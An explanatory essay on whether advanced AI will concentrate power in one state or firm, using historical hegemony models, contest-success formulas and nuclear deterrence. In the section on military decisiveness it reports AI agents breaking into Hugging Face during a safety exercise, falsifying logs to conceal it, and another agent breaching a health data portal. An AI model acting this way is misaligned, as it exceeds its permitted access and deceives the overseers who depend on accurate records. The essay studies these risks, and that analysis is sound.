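# Concentration of power through AI: does competition among states and firms lead to one dominant actor or keep power spread?

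## What would it mean for one actor to dominate, and why might AI bring it about?

Concentration of power through artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI and robotics will leave far fewer states, firms or people making important decisions than today. In the extreme case, one of them could overrule everyone else. Some writers expect the leader in AI to pull away from its rivals, while others expect those rivals to copy it, catch up or combine against it.

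Printing presses weakened the church and strengthened merchants in the cities, and industrial machinery later gave capitalists much of the power that landowners had held. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, an overview from a career-advice organisation, contrasts these cases with AI, which might replace many kinds of labour at once, whereas a spinning jenny replaced only one. At present, anyone who wants to do something large needs many other people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run. Those people leave if they don't find the work at least acceptable, but an actor with enough capable AI might manage without them.

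### Power and dominance

The sociologist Max Weber defined power as the probability that one actor in a social relationship can "carry out his own will despite resistance". Stead and Hobbs build on this definition in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. It suits the subject because it depends on whether an actor can overcome resistance, so even the richest or best-armed actor does not dominate if others can still block what it wants. Power is also relative under this definition, so a country can lose it without becoming poorer if its rivals grow stronger faster.

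Power becomes more concentrated when important decisions require the agreement of fewer actors. Mild cases include a parliament losing its say over the budget and a market going from ten suppliers to three. The extreme case is a dominant actor, meaning a state, firm or group that can get its way on important matters even if all others resist together. A state that could defeat any single rival but would have to give way to a coalition is not dominant.

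The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead, technological or other, large enough to permit complete world domination. A state could hold such a lead without ever becoming dominant, for example if it declined to use the lead and lost it after a year. Stead and Hobbs apply the term more narrowly, to a lead in AI-enabled military and intelligence capabilities that would neutralise adversaries' defences and deterrents.

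They also set three conditions for an extreme case of AI-driven concentration: AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, the holders must use it to disempower most people, and the result must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. These conditions are stricter than dominance in that they exclude a company that dominates its market if a court could still break it up. They are also looser, because a small group can meet them even if none of its members could defeat all the others.

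### Three levels

Power can concentrate among states, among firms and within a state. Among states, the extreme is hegemony, in which one state controls or clearly overpowers all others in its region or in the world. The alternative is a balance of power, in which no state can overpower the rest, often because weaker states combine against the strongest. Among firms, one company could end up controlling the AI that everyone else needs. Within a state, power is more concentrated when the government has to persuade or satisfy fewer people before it can act.

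Power can concentrate at one of these levels while staying spread at another. In 1967 sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, a case that 80,000 Hours cites to show how small a successful coup can be. A few men took over the government, but the number of countries in the world stayed the same. If small groups did this in every country and used automated police and armies to keep control, the balance of power among states would be intact, but nearly everyone on earth would have lost their say in government. In the reverse case, a single democracy would dominate the world while its own voters kept control of it.

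Concentration of power at one level can also make concentration possible at another. 80,000 Hours illustrates this with an invented scenario. A US company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029. The government, fearing China, merges the country's AI projects under one council. Apex secures three of the council's nine seats and provides its security systems, data analytics and AI advisers. By 2035 the US economy has tripled while other nations have stagnated, and the executives of two firms steer the council through the advice their systems give. The scenario shows why someone counting only surviving countries or competing firms could miss most of what had happened, though it is not evidence of how likely any of this is.

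No institution today makes all the important decisions, so a group that seized one government would still be far from ruling the world. 80,000 Hours considers the United States and China the worrying exceptions, because a group that seized either might turn a national lead in AI into world dominance.

### How spread out is power today?

As a baseline, 80,000 Hours says that no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP (gross domestic product, the value of everything produced in a year) and no company earns as much as 1%. The company figure is correct, but whether the country figure is correct depends on how one converts currencies.

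The United States is slightly over the line at market exchange rates. Voronoi's *The World's 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*, a chart based on forecasts from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), puts the US economy at $31.8 trillion out of $123.6 trillion, or about 26%. The forecasting firm FocusEconomics has a similar US figure of $32.1 trillion. China ranks first at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for price differences between countries. On that measure, the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) gives China 19.6% of world output in 2025 and the United States 14.6%. Market rates are probably the better guide to what a country can buy abroad, such as advanced chips, and purchasing power parity to what it can make or hire at home. No country comes close to half of world output on either measure.

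For companies, 80,000 Hours used the example of Walmart, then the largest by revenue, whose $680 billion was about 0.6% of world GDP. Amazon has since overtaken it, with revenue of over $700 billion in 2025 according to Fortune (2026). That is still about 0.6% of world output, which the IMF puts at $118.2 trillion for that year. Comparing revenue with GDP overstates a company's share of the economy, because revenue includes what a firm pays its suppliers, while GDP counts only the value each firm adds. Even so, the combined revenue of the "Magnificent Seven", the largest American technology companies, is only about 2% of world GDP. The 500 largest companies in the world have a combined revenue of $43.1 trillion, a little over a third of world GDP.

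Output is an imperfect measure of power, because a company can be tiny next to the world economy and still control something that others cannot do without. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the market for AI chips by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Power within states is also already less evenly spread than the output figures suggest. By 80,000 Hours' count, over two billion people live in electoral democracies, and almost six billion live in countries without free and fair elections.

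Growth is also more concentrated than output. In October 2026 the IMF said 32 countries accounted for 95% of global growth, down from 54 in April, as Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026) reported. The IMF noted a widening gap between countries that benefit from AI and those that have been bypassed. But the same forecasts also reflect a war in the Middle East and oil at over $100 a barrel, so the drop can't be attributed to AI alone.

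### What kind of AI?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. These models are expensive to train. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate of $480 million for Grok-4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Developers also use some models without releasing them, so the best model on sale to the public is not always the best in existence. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. The developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded, so open-weight models are one way a lead can shrink.

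Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work that people do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sets a more exact standard, requiring a system to outperform at least 90% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. AI has already passed expert level on some narrow tests. In early 2023 the best models did little better than guess on a set of hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but by early 2025 they outscored people who held or were studying for doctorates in those subjects. Systems in late 2026 can do at least that well, although answering set questions is much less demanding than running a laboratory or a ministry.

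Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, if it does. In an older survey, AI researchers' combined forecast was a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. The same researchers' forecast for the full automation of all human occupations didn't reach 50% until 2116. The two questions are similar, so the 69-year gap between the answers is a good reason not to rely heavily on either date.

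An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* bases its case for one on growth rates. The world's total research effort grows by less than 5% a year. The computation used in notable frontier training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, and better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. Multiplying the two gives a more than tenfold yearly improvement in training. Anthropic, an AI company, informally estimates that techniques developers apply after the main training run add perhaps another factor of three, which would bring the total to more than thirtyfold a year.

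As long as AI does only a small share of the world's research, growth at this pace barely affects total research effort. Once AI contributes about as much as human researchers, the total starts to grow at a rate closer to AI's own. Some of the added effort goes into improving AI, which increases research effort further. The argument is weakest in assuming that more thinking leads to more progress. The paper predicts smaller gains in fields that depend on slow or expensive experiments, and if AI research is one of those fields, the feedback could die out.

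### Two questions

Whether any of this would produce a dominant actor depends largely on whether the leader's advantage grows or shrinks over time, and on whether other actors have the means and motive to stop the leader.

A leader whose advantage is shrinking has to turn it into something lasting, such as territory or control of an institution, before its rivals catch up. If the advantage is growing, the leader can wait, but its rivals have a reason to act early. Even a growing lead does not guarantee dominance, since others may control weapons, laws or supplies that the leader cannot get around. States can resist through alliances and nuclear arsenals. Rival firms can offer competing products, and governments can regulate or break up a company that gets too far ahead. Inside a country, resistance can come from courts, elections, strikes and officers who refuse orders.

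The motive to resist is easier to overlook. A country that profits from trade with the leader, or a public that enjoys cheap and useful AI, may see no reason to resist until it is too late. People who do not understand what is happening will not resist either. 80,000 Hours calls deliberate or accidental damage to that understanding "epistemic interference". It lists this as one of three routes to extreme concentration, along with outright seizures of power and the build-up of overwhelming wealth. It says epistemic interference is the least studied of the three, and the experts it consulted disagreed about which mattered most.

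The main forces that favour consolidation are these:

- The first developer to automate AI research could improve its systems faster than anyone behind it can follow.
- Frontier models cost so much to train that only a few firms may be able to stay in the race.
- A country or company with superexponential growth, meaning growth whose percentage rate itself rises over time, could come to outweigh the rest of the world combined.
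- Robots that build more robots would favour whichever countries save the most and regulate the least, and those may be autocracies.
- A ruler with automated soldiers, officials and workers would depend on fewer people.
- A large enough lead in AI-enabled weapons, intelligence and hacking could disable the defences of rival states.
- Fear of misuse gives governments and companies a reason to restrict the most capable systems to a few users.

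Other forces favour pluralism, in which power stays spread among many actors:

- Technological diffusion, the spread of a technique from its developers to others by trade, copying, hiring or theft, erodes a leader's advantage.
- Automated research may speed up progress only a little or only briefly, which would let laggards catch up.
- Progress may come to depend less on costly training and more on computation at the time of use, which more firms could afford.
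- Most people who hold power today would lose it to a dominant actor, so they have a reason to combine against one.
- Nuclear weapons may make conquest too dangerous to attempt, whatever the attacker's lead in AI.
- Very large states and firms have been hard to manage, and AI may not remove every cause of the difficulty.
- Anyone planning to seize power with AI systems has to worry that the systems will not obey.

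## Did rival states in the past merge into one empire or stay divided?

For most of the past two thousand years, China has been under a single government, while Europe has been divided among many. Yet their early histories look much alike. In both regions, rival states fought constantly, formed alliances and tried to conquer one another.

Levine and Modica (2013), in *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State*, argue that one state usually comes out on top when societies compete by war. Levine and Modica, who are economists, counted the years in which a single state ruled each of several regions:

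| Region | Period | Length in years | Years without a single ruler | Share under one state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 221 BCE to 2013 CE | 2,234 | 630 | 72% |
| Egypt | 2686 to 1069 BCE | 1,617 | 205 | 87% |
| Persia | 550 BCE to 651 CE | 1,201 | 190 | 84% |

They also count Rome's 422 years as ruler of the Mediterranean and the Ottoman Empire's 304 years between its conquest of Egypt and the Greek revolution. The two large exceptions are India and continental Europe after the fall of the Western Roman Empire, where no state held the whole region for long.

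The shares in the table depend partly on where the counting starts. All three periods begin with one state already in charge, and the Chinese period leaves out the centuries of division before 221 BCE. If the count began in 656 BCE, around the time the Chinese states became a single system of alliances and wars, China's share would fall to about 60%. In a later chapter for *The Handbook of Historical Economics* (2021), Levine and Modica report a lower figure, with hegemony about 37% of the time across China, India and Europe over roughly two thousand years before the Industrial Revolution. That figure gives Europe half the weight of the other two. Hegemony was common, but whether it was the norm depended on the region.

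### Why winning makes the next win easier

Levine and Modica's explanation starts with two societies that share a fixed amount of land. Each society has a level of state power, meaning its ability to prevail in conflict, for every unit of land it holds. Its total strength is that level multiplied by its land. In each period at most one unit of land changes hands, and a society's risk of losing one depends on a force ratio:

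(outsiders' strength + own strength) ÷ (outsiders' strength + rival's strength)

A society below a certain threshold runs a substantial risk of losing land, while the risk above it is very small. Conquering land strengthens the winner and weakens the loser, so each victory makes the next one more likely, and eventually one side holds all the land.

The strength of the outsiders determines whether that side can keep it. The model treats outsiders as equally disruptive to both societies, so their strength is added to both halves of the ratio. The stronger they are, the closer the ratio gets to 1, whatever the two rivals have. Suppose the threshold is 3, and an empire with a strength of 10 has taken all its rival's land. If the outsiders have a strength of 2, the ratio is 12/2, or 6, and the empire is safe. If they have a strength of 8, the ratio is 18/8, or 2.25, and rebels have a good chance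 of breaking off a province. In the general version of the model, with any number of societies, weak outsiders lead to long periods of hegemony by whichever stable society has the most state power, while strong outsiders eliminate this tendency.

In the model, even a safe empire eventually falls because luck plays a part. Rebels need a long run of luck to beat a large state, so most revolts fail and the few that succeed tend to do so quickly. The chapter in Bisin and Federico's handbook uses the end of China's Qing dynasty as an example. The dynasty survived a series of wars and uprisings between 1839 and 1910, including one that lasted fifteen years, but the revolt of 1911 brought it down in less than a year. Warlords, Nationalists, Communists and Japanese invaders then fought for about 35 years, after which the Communists took the country in about three. This example fits the model, but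 a single case can't establish a general pattern.

### The role of outsiders

In this model, an outsider can raid or intervene in a region while its own homeland is hard to invade. Levine and Modica think outsiders explain both of the big exceptions, Europe and India. The Vikings, protected by the sea, raided early medieval Europe, and England later intervened repeatedly in continental wars, always on the weaker side. Invaders from Central Asia repeatedly entered India across deserts and mountains, but no Indian state ever conquered Central Asia.

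China's outsiders were the Mongols, and Levine and Modica put Mongolia's population at only 0.2% of China's in 1820. Scandinavia's population was 5% of Western Europe's in the year 1000, and the United Kingdom's was 8%, rising to 19% by 1820. They estimate Central Asia's at about 5% of India's. This pattern fits the theory, since China had the smallest outsiders relative to its own population and has the longest record of unity.

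But population is a poor measure of military strength. The Mongols conquered all of China in the thirteenth century, and Levine and Modica count the dynasty they founded as one of China's hegemonies. The Mongolian figure also dates from long after that conquest, which Levine and Modica later say drained Mongolia of people. The Central Asian figure relies on the assumption that a population ratio from 1950 also held in 1820.

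The later chapter tests the theory more formally by dividing the history of China, India and Europe into 15 epochs, rating the strength of outsiders and of fortifications in each, and comparing the predicted outcome with the actual one. The theory fails only for the Sui and Tang dynasties, when China was united despite strong outsiders. This result is less impressive because Levine and Modica assigned the ratings themselves, and some of their judgements changed between the two works. In 2013 they considered China's outsiders too small to prevent hegemony, but in 2021 they rated them as strong for most of the years from 221 to 1279. They also classified the Song dynasty as a hegemony until 1127 in the first work but as one of several competing states in the second, where they reclassified Mughal India as a hegemony.

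The Korean War shows the mechanism more clearly. In September 1950 North Korea had almost overrun the South when a US-led force landed and reversed the war. As that force advanced north, China entered on North Korea's side, and the war became a stalemate. Each side's success brought in a new opponent, whereas gaining land ordinarily makes a side harder to stop. The handbook chapter finds that the front tends to stabilize if outsiders step in only when the weaker side is nearly beaten, or commit so early that neither side can advance. Help between those extremes can prolong the war, because each side can recover enough to attack again. By the chapter's count, deaths in the Korean standoff since 1950 average 8 per 100,000 people a year, compared with 170 in Vietnam.

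### Why the strongest states survive, and not the best to live in

War favours states that are good at fighting, which are not necessarily the states that make their people well off. Levine and Modica illustrate this difference with a simple model of a state in which officials choose how many soldiers to maintain and producers choose how hard to work. The officials would rather spend revenue on jewellery than on swords, but they need swords to collect it.

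The number of soldiers that officials keep depends on the checks they face. If courts and appeals can block every tax demand, extra soldiers bring in no revenue, so officials keep few. As the checks weaken, each soldier becomes more useful for collecting taxes, and officials keep more. Beyond a certain point, they can collect all they want with fewer soldiers, so state power peaks at an intermediate level of checks. Unless state power also supplies very valuable public goods, the checks at this peak are weaker than would be best for the population as a whole, because higher taxes discourage work. Conflict between societies favours the level of checks that produces the most power, so the empires that last have high taxes, well-paid officials and low welfare.

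Technology can change this result. Levine and Modica suggest that the Soviet Union could compete while assembly-line manufacturing, which suits central planning, was the leading technology, and fell behind when newer technologies favoured decentralised economies. Nothing in this account of conquest makes a state that treats people well more likely to win, though how far rulers have had to bargain with their subjects for revenue is a separate matter.

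### Is there a tendency towards balance?

Many scholars of international relations have expected rival states to stay divided. Kenneth Waltz argued that states which want to survive, and have no higher authority to protect them, tend to produce a balance of power because they build up their own strength or join forces against whoever threatens to dominate. Robert Gilpin added that conquest becomes harder as it goes on, since armies lose strength far from home and conquered people have to be governed. Victoria Hui, in *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics* (2004), objects that these theories generalise from Europe and leave out what an ambitious state can do to overcome other states' resistance and the growing difficulty of conquest.

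In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) examine eight cases covering more than 2,000 years of politics among states and find no general tendency towards balance. Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007) present longer versions of the cases in their book *Balance of Power in World History*, which starts with Assyria and the ancient Middle East between 900 and 600 BCE and also covers Greece, Rome, India, China, the Americas and East Asia.

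States often tried to balance against a rising power, but each preferred that others bear the burden, and they could not always tell which rival was the most dangerous. Copying a successful rival's reforms also meant taking on powerful groups at home. Whether one state came to dominate then depended largely on two factors that balance-of-power theory leaves out. The first was whether the aspiring hegemon had an administration that could turn conquered people into taxpayers and soldiers. The second was whether the system was still expanding, which made balance more likely because new powers could enter from beyond its edges. This second factor resembles Levine and Modica's outsiders, although the two groups of researchers reached it by very different methods.

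The eight cases show that a balance of power does not always form, but they are too few and too deliberately chosen to show how often to expect hegemony. Hui wrote the Chinese case study, so her own article is not independent support for it.

### How Qin conquered its rivals

For more than three centuries, the states of ancient China behaved much as Waltz would predict. An alliance led by Qi checked the southern state of Chu in 656 BCE, and Jin checked it again in 632. Wu captured Chu's capital in 506, but overextended itself and fell to a neighbour in 473. Wei and Qi each tried and failed to dominate the other states in the fourth and third centuries.

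Qin, on the western edge, was one of the weaker great powers until it began a programme of reforms in 356 BCE. It replaced nobles with appointed officials and built an administration that reached down to individual households. It gave land to every registered man and taxed most of what he produced above subsistence. It also introduced universal conscription, rewarding victorious soldiers with land and honours and punishing deserters with torture or death. Other states had tried most of these measures, but Qin applied them more thoroughly.

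Hui's count of wars involving great powers shows the effect. Qin started 11 of the 161 wars between 656 and 357 BCE. Between 356 and 221 BCE, it started 51 of 95 and won 47 of those 51. Its rivals joined forces against it only eight times. Qin defeated or broke up five of these alliances, and the other three won, but not decisively enough to stop it. Meanwhile, the other six states kept attacking one another, in 27 of the 95 wars.

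The other Chinese states had some reason not to unite against Qin, which for a long time did not look like the main threat. Qi was the leading power from 341 BCE, and Qin caught up only in 288. Four years later an alliance crushed Qi, leaving Qin as the obvious danger, but by then most of the other states had lost too much to resist it. By 257, Qin held about half the territory in the system.

Deception and bribery also helped Qin. In 312 BCE it offered Chu 600 li of land (a li is about half a kilometre) to abandon its alliance with Qi, but handed over only 6 li after Chu did so. In 247 BCE an alliance under the sole command of a Wei general pushed Qin's army back to the Yellow River. Qin bribed officials at the Wei court to spread a rumour that the general wanted the throne. The king dismissed him, and no effective alliance ever formed again. Qin also killed defeated soldiers in huge numbers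 so that the losing states could not rebuild.

Qin conquered the remaining states in only nine years, from 230 to 221 BCE. Those states already had their own administrations, and Qin turned the states into prefectures and counties. The Qin dynasty collapsed in 206 BCE, but its administrative system made it much easier for the Han dynasty to reunite the empire.

### Why nobody mastered Europe

France and the Habsburgs, the first great rivals in early modern Europe, wanted to dominate as much as Qin did, but in Hui's account their methods weakened them. They hired mercenaries when they could have conscripted their own people, borrowed against future taxes, and sold public offices to raise cash. Unpaid mercenaries mutinied, lenders took over future revenue, and officials who had bought their posts pocketed much of the rest. Both powers were often close to bankruptcy, so their wars rarely ended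 in a conquest that either could hold, and they balanced each other largely because both were weak.

After the Revolution, France introduced conscription, direct rule and a national tax system, and under Napoleon it came close to dominating the continent by 1810. Hui compares Napoleon's invasion of Russia in 1812 with Qin's campaign against Chu, each of which mobilised 600,000 men. Qin raised its whole army from its own population, while Napoleon's allies supplied half of his, even though France alone may have had more people than all the Warring States together. Two of those allies, Prussia and Austria, later changed sides. Britain, protected by the sea and able to borrow cheaply from its own public, could pay them to do so.

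Some historians and political scientists think Napoleon fell because he overreached, and that the coalition against him mattered much less. Hui considers this a false choice, since anyone who wants to rule a whole system of states must eventually attack neutral states and former allies. Qin did this too, but Napoleon faced stronger opposition with fewer means of his own.

### Was geography decisive?

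Hui gives chance and policy a large role. She suggests that if France had kept up the tax and army reforms it began in the fifteenth century, Europe might have followed a path more like China's. The historian Walter Scheidel is much more sceptical. In *Escape from Rome* (2019), he examines the main candidates for rebuilding an empire on Rome's scale in Europe, including Charlemagne, the Habsburgs and Napoleon, and concludes that none had a realistic chance. After Rome fell, European rulers gradually lost the ability to tax, and nobles, towns and the Church gained power that no king could easily take back.

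Scheidel also argues that mounted nomads from the Eurasian steppe did much to encourage empire, because the threat they posed drove neighbouring states to unite and because nomads founded empires by conquest. Much of Western Europe lay beyond their reach. In Levine and Modica's account, strong outsiders instead break empires up. China under the Mongols and Mughal India, whose founder came from Central Asia, fit Scheidel's account better, while England's long record of helping the weaker side in Europe fits Levine and Modica's. An outsider's aims therefore seem to matter as much as its strength.

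Physical geography may also explain why China tended to unify and Europe tended to stay divided. Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama, Lin and Sng tested this by computer simulation in *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (2023). They divided the map into small cells, started each one as an independent state, and let neighbours fight. Productive land gave a state more resources, while mountains and other difficult terrain made conquest harder. The simulations tended to produce a unified China and a divided Europe. The terrain alone was enough to produce this difference, and so was the location of good farmland. North China's large, fertile plain was especially important, because a state that controlled it had far more resources than any neighbour.

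Hui replies to geographic explanations in general that China has serious barriers too, including the Qin and Taihang mountains and the Yangtze and Yellow rivers, which is partly why separate states formed there. This is a fair answer to the claim that China is simply flat, but not to the simulations, which compare how much of an obstacle the barriers are and where the productive land lies. Terrain is less useful for explaining when states unite. The same rivers and mountains were there during China's centuries of division and when Qin united it, and the Alps did not prevent Rome from ruling on both sides of them.

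The explanations are largely compatible. Geography probably explains why China reunited after each collapse while Europe did not, and the reforms and stratagems Hui describes probably explain why Qin was the first state to unify China and why it succeeded when it did.

### Applying the record to the whole world

Every region in these studies was part of a larger world. The world as a whole has no outside, so no outside power can intervene, as England did, and no new powers can enter. If the outsiders' strength in Levine and Modica's formula falls towards zero, the force ratio of a state that holds everything grows without limit, and the model predicts lasting hegemony by the society with the most state power. Levine and Modica leave differences in technology out of their calculations, but they expect that the society with superior technology would prevail if there were little outside influence.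 A large enough national lead in AI would be such an advantage.

Levine and Modica do not expect a world hegemony. Their model applies where geography does not hinder conquest, and in 2013 they thought the oceans were still enough of a military obstacle to make American or Chinese rule over the world unlikely. They hoped the United States would prevent any one of five rivals in Eurasia (Europe, Russia, China, India and the Islamic countries) from dominating the rest, as England had done among the states of Europe. This suggests that a state within the system can act as the outsider if others can't easily invade it. Nuclear weapons may offer similar protection without an ocean. If AI-enabled weapons could overcome these defences, the protected states would lose the security that lets them support a balance.

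The comparison with England also assumes that the protected state wants a balance. Qin seems to have helped maintain a balance between Jin and Chu from 632 to 546 BCE, when both sought it as an ally. Three centuries later, Qin conquered Chu and the three states that Jin had split into.

The historical shares cannot be used to estimate the probability of a world hegemony. China's successive dynasties do not count as separate trials, since each inherited officials, institutions and an ideal of unity from those before it. The whole world has been a single system of states for a few centuries at most, and it has yet to produce a state that could overpower all the others together. Power may also shift at a very different pace with AI. Qin needed 135 years from its first reforms to its final conquest, which gave its rivals several chances to stop it. A rapid rise in AI capability could give today's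 states fewer chances, though it could equally alarm them sooner, as Napoleon's sudden rise alarmed Europe.

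## When does a military lead turn into domination?

Qin turned its military lead into an empire, while Napoleon held his for a few years and lost it. The economist Jack Hirshleifer used a formula, the contest success function, that helps explain why some leads grow and others fade. It relates the effort two sides put into a conflict to how well each of them does:

A's success ÷ B's success = (A's effort ÷ B's effort)^m

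The exponent m is the "decisiveness" of conflict, or how much an advantage in force counts. The stronger side does only slightly better than the weaker one when m is low, but gets nearly everything when m is high. Success can mean a side's chance of winning a war outright or, if the two sides negotiate under the threat of war, its share of whatever they are dividing.

Suppose the leader puts in 60 units of effort and its rival 40, a ratio of 1.5. If m is 1, the leader's share is 60%, the same as its share of the effort. If m is 0.5, the ratio of success is the square root of 1.5, and the leader gets only about 55%. If m is 3, the ratio is 1.5 cubed, or about 3.4, and the leader gets 77%.

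Even 77% is a long way from domination, since a state with those odds would lose almost one war in four. Decisiveness matters much more when the result of one contest determines each side's strength in the next. The table starts from the same 60:40 lead and uses each side's share after one round as its effort in the following round:

| Leader's share | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
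| After one round | 55% | 60% | 69% | 77% |
| After two rounds | 53% | 60% | 84% | 97% |
| After three rounds | 51% | 60% | 96% | Over 99.9% |

The two sides converge if m is below 1, and the gap between them widens faster with every round if m is above 1. At m = 1.1, the leader would need 22 rounds to get as far as it would in three rounds at m = 2, so rivals would have much longer to react.

In Hirshleifer's own models, each side also decides how to divide its resources between production and fighting. *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer 1995) concludes that a system of independent rivals can last only if decisiveness (m) is low enough and everyone's income stays above the minimum needed to survive. *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (Hirshleifer 2000) adds that one side is likely to dominate in the long run unless decisiveness is fairly low, because success builds on itself, as it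 does in Levine and Modica's model.

These models treat each side as a single decision-maker. *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production* (Hausken, 2006) instead treats each side as a group of people who would rather leave the fighting to others in the group, and finds that rivalry can then remain stable even when decisiveness (m) is above 1. Higher decisiveness still makes the balance easier to upset and reduces the number of groups that can coexist. Hausken's result depends on people having interests of their own. A state with automated soldiers and workers would have fewer people trying to avoid the fighting, so it might behave more like the single decision-maker in Hirshleifer's models.

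Wealth does not automatically become military strength either. In *Anarchy*, a survey of this research, Skaperdas (2005) points out that a country has to give up other goods to make weapons. A country that is very good at making those goods gives up more of them for each weapon, so it may choose to make fewer weapons. In his simplest model, when each country's share of the combined output equals its share of the weapons, a country twice as productive as its rival makes about 71% as many weapons and ends up with only 41% of the output. Skaperdas warns against taking this literally, because in more general models a country with more resources usually has more power. Still, AI that only made offices and civilian factories more productive would not necessarily make a country stronger in war, while AI that made weapons better or cheaper would be more likely to.

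### Would AI make conflict more decisive?

Military technology has probably changed decisiveness (m) before. Skaperdas suggests that m was higher in the Thirty Years' War of 1618 to 1648, with its large armies and artillery, than in medieval wars between feudal levies. Nobody has measured m for a war fought with advanced AI, so predictions depend on how AI would change particular weapons.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) uses the term "dominance doctrine" for the belief that the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI could easily disable everyone else's defences. The predictions behind this belief are conjecture about systems that do not yet exist. People who hold it expect AI to produce cyberattacks that prevent a rival from retaliating, huge coordinated drone swarms, and systems that make battlefield information impossible to trust. Leopold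 Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in the paper, suggests that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

The best evidence so far comes from hacking incidents. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 autonomous agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise in 2026 and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. These cases show that AI agents can break into real organisations without anyone ordering them to. They are weak evidence that AI could disable a nuclear arsenal, because militaries work hard to isolate and duplicate the systems that control nuclear weapons.

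Drones are a less clear case. Russia and Ukraine have both used them in enormous numbers, yet the front moved slowly from 2023 to 2025, partly because drones made it dangerous for either army to advance. A weapon that both sides have can make war less decisive. The war doesn't test the dominance doctrine's prediction, which is about what happens when only one side has the best drones.

Nuclear weapons are the main reason to expect low decisiveness among the great powers. The contest function depends on the ratio between two sides' efforts, whereas nuclear deterrence depends on how many warheads survive an attack. Suppose a country has 100 warheads and an attacker can destroy or intercept each one with 99% reliability. If the outcomes are independent, the attacker has only a 37% chance of stopping all of them. Raising that chance to 95% would require about 99.95% reliability against each warhead.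 An attacker that was far stronger in every other respect could therefore still lose one or two cities.

Current missile defences are far from able to stop a large nuclear attack. In 2025 the United States had 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, while Russia had well over a thousand long-range warheads ready for use. A state could also try to find and destroy a rival's weapons before they are launched. AI could help find them by combining satellite images, intercepted signals and sonar, and mobile missiles on land are probably easier to find this way than submarines. But nobody has publicly demonstrated a way to track all of a rival's submarines at once, and the rival can respond with decoys, quieter engines or more missiles.

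The independence assumption matters because a cyberattack on the system that sends launch orders could disable every warhead together, in which case building more of them would not help. Whether AI could reliably carry out such an attack therefore matters more than whether it could improve each interceptor a little. An attacker would also have to be confident that the attack would work the first time, without a full rehearsal.

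### Why didn't the American nuclear monopoly lead to world rule?

The closest historical precedent is the period from July 1945, when the United States tested the first atomic bomb, to August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. Atomic bombs were only one part of each country's strength during this period. If they had been the only part, the ratio of American to Soviet strength would have been infinite, and the contest function would predict total American success at any value of m.

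The United States had about 9 atomic bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948. Teams took roughly two days to assemble one, and only a few dozen bombers could carry them. The American armed forces had shrunk from about 12 million people to about 1.5 million by 1947, and the Soviet army still occupied much of Eastern Europe. In May 1949 a US military committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon assessed a planned atomic offensive against 70 Soviet cities. The committee estimated that the offensive would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. It did not expect the offensive alone to make the Soviet Union surrender or to prevent the Soviet army from advancing quickly into Western Europe.

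The American government also did not try to conquer the world. Some officers favoured a preventive war, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with one to make it accept international control of atomic energy. President Truman instead offered in 1946 to give up the bomb once an international authority with powers of inspection was in place, but the Soviet Union refused. The Soviet Union did not give way everywhere during the American monopoly. It blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, and the United States and its allies flew in supplies for almost a year.

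American officials also overestimated how long their nuclear monopoly would last. In July 1949 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month. Soviet scientists had help from spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who passed on details of the plutonium bomb. A leader in AI could make the same mistake about its rivals.

A large AI lead might confer more power than the American nuclear monopoly did. AI might help extend the lead that produced it, whereas an atomic bomb could not help design a better bomb. AI could also improve intelligence, weapons and factories at the same time. A leader with enough chips could run many copies of a new system almost immediately, while the United States took years to build its first few hundred bombs. But China and Russia can now retaliate with nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union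 could not do in 1946. Disarming either of them would be harder for a leader in AI than anything the Harmon committee considered, and the committee was doubtful even about that. The monopoly is good evidence that one extraordinary weapon is not enough for world rule, but it does not show what would follow from a lead in nearly every military technology at once.

### How rivals can respond

Weaker states can combine against the leader. Suppose the odds of winning a war equal the ratio of the two sides' strengths raised to the power m, and the winner takes over the loser's strength. A state with 60 units of strength faces two rivals with 20 each. If m is 2 and the leader fights them one at a time, it has a 90% chance of winning the first war and then a 94% chance of winning the second, so an 85% chance of beating both. If the rivals fight together, the leader's chance of beating them falls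 to 69%. If m is 1, its chance is 60% either way, so in this example the alliance helps the rivals only at the higher m, where the leader's advantage is also larger.

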